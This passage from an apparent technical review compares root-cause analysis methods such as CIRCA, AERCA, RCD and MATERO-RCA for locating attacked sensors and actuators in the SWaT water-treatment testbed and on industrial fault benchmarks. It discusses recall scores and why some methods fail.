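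On four synthetic datasets built to fit its assumptions, AERCA had a recall at 3 of at least 0.996. Han and colleagues suggest that it did worse on SWaT because some variables share hidden causes and because some effects appear in the same time step as their causes. Sampling every ten seconds makes the second problem worse, since SWaT's controllers react within milliseconds.

RCD (Root Cause Discovery) compares data from before and during a failure. It adds a variable that is 0 in normal operation and 1 during the failure, then looks for variables that still depend on it after accounting for other variables. In the LIT-301 attack, for example, RCD could rule out the pump, whose behaviour is normal given the level reading. RCD learns only the part of the causal graph it needs to find these variables.

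CIRCA (Causal Inference-based Root Cause Analysis) uses a causal graph based on knowledge of the system to predict each variable from its direct causes. It identifies as root causes the variables whose behaviour has changed most given those direct causes, which is essentially the conditional outlier score. Its results are only as good as the graph, and for SWaT somebody would have to derive one from the pipes and control programs.

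ε-Diagnosis is simpler and uses no graph. It tests for each variable whether the readings differ between the normal and abnormal periods, so it can't separate a cause from a strong symptom. On SWaT it still beat RCD and CIRCA.

Researchers developed RCD and CIRCA for online services, where one faulty program slows the programs that depend on it. The methods' good scores on MSDS, which records such a system, are consistent with that purpose. Han and colleagues ran both methods from a public software library.

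The SWaT scores of RCD and CIRCA also look odd because they are identical at every list length, and again in a separate test that required the right time step as well as the right variable. Two different algorithms would be unlikely to agree so exactly if both were working. More likely, neither found anything and both returned some default order. If so, the zeros show that these programs failed on this data, but they don't show that a causal graph is useless in a water plant.

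### Attacks that stayed unsolved

The VAE version of conditional attribution ranked every manipulated variable in its top three for 17 of the 36 attacks, only some of them for 5, and none for 14. The UMAP version also missed 14, and each version failed on four attacks where the other found an attacked component. The choice of compression method therefore affects some of the diagnoses, although it has nothing to do with the plant's physics.

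Both versions missed the other ten attacks, including attacks on the valves MV-504 and MV-303 and one on a pump and a flow meter at once. In five of these attacks, the attacked components didn't even rank in the top ten.

Attacked actuators were harder to identify than attacked sensors, as in the tests by Fung and colleagues. In five attacks on a single level sensor, flow meter or analyser, the VAE version gave the attacked device between 79 and 95 percent of total attribution. In attacks on a single pump or valve, the attacked device never got more than 29 percent. Three similar windows may not be enough to show whether a valve should have been open at that moment.

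Attack 19 is among the ten failures. ShaTS assigned 91.7 percent of the attribution to AIT-504 in this attack, but neither version of conditional attribution ranked it in the top three. In attack 20, also on AIT-504, both conditional versions assigned it more than 92 percent. The detector in the ShaTS test was trained on labelled attacks, probably including part of attack 19, while the detectors here were trained only on normal operation. The strong ShaTS result may therefore be due as much to the detector as to the grouping.

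Timing explains at least one miss. In attack 36, on the level sensor LIT-101, recall at 3 was zero, but a separate measure, which combines how early and for how long an attacked component is in the top three, was 0.716 out of 1. LIT-101 must have been near the top for much of the attack, but not in the ranking used to calculate recall.

Mishra and colleagues also tried their method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers confirmed that it found the right group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they checked. The researchers also injected artificial faults, such as spikes, drifts and dropouts, into individual sensors. Nothing else in the furnace reacts to an artificial fault, so this test resembles the benchmark where attribution methods did much better than on real attacks.

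### A benchmark that supplies the graph

To find out whether the causal methods failed on SWaT for lack of a good graph, one can give them one. Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026) do this in *MATERO-RCA*, using five groups of industrial data. One of them, causRCA, combines real recordings of normal operation with 100 faults produced on a test rig, and experts drew its graph of 92 variables and alarms. Another is a simulation of four connected tanks, with a graph derived from the physics. A third simulates commands whose responses arrive after a varying delay. The table shows how often each method ranked a true root cause first:

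| Method | causRCA | Four tanks | Delayed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCA | 78.3% | 97.1% | 43.3% |
| AERCA, learned influences | 68.3% | 45.7% | 10.0% |
| AERCA, limited to the supplied graph | 74.4% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| BARO | 87.2% | 68.6% | 0.0% |
| Smooth Traversal | 67.5% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
| MATERO-RCA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

CIRCA, which scored zero on SWaT, did very well on the tanks and ranked every root cause in its top three on causRCA. This supports the view that its failure on SWaT came from the graph or the set-up. The supplied graph also helped AERCA on the tanks. The causRCA percentages aren't comparable with recall on SWaT, because they average four overlapping views of the same faults, some with as few as 11 variables and alarms, and all methods chose only among variables upstream of the alarm.

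BARO, which scores each variable by how abruptly its readings changed, beat CIRCA on causRCA without modelling causes. The restriction to upstream variables gave it some help from the graph, but its result still shows that abnormality alone can locate many industrial faults. It failed completely on the delayed responses. If a valve opens two seconds late, the command and the valve each look normal, and only the delay between them is wrong.

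MATERO-RCA, which Tao and colleagues propose, looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the alarm. For each candidate set of up to three variables, it tries to alter their recorded histories so that the alarm conditions disappear and every variable again fits its direct causes. A fault can be either a false reading, where only that variable's history may change, or a physical change, where the histories of downstream variables may change too. CALI makes the same distinction, but for single readings instead of whole histories.

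Its near-perfect scores warrant some caution because the researchers generated four of the five groups of data themselves, with simulated faults of exactly these two kinds. Most of its remaining errors in identifying the full set of root causes occurred when a physical fault produced responses unlike anything in the normal data, which an inventive attacker might try to do.

Removing 3 of the 22 physical arrows from the graph of the four tanks lowered the share of cases in which the method ranked the right variable first from 100 to 96.6 percent on average. In all the new mistakes, the method put a variable directly downstream of the faulty tank level first, because the graph no longer showed that the level could affect it. Adding up to five false arrows did not change which variable ranked first, but the method more often named healthy variables alongside the right one.

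Tao and colleagues didn't test SHAP, ShaTS or conditional attribution. Conditional attribution would be the most interesting to add, because it scores each signal relative to its context and might flag a valve that acts late without information about what controls it. Neither SWaT comparison tested CIRCA with a graph drawn from the plant's own pipes and control programs.
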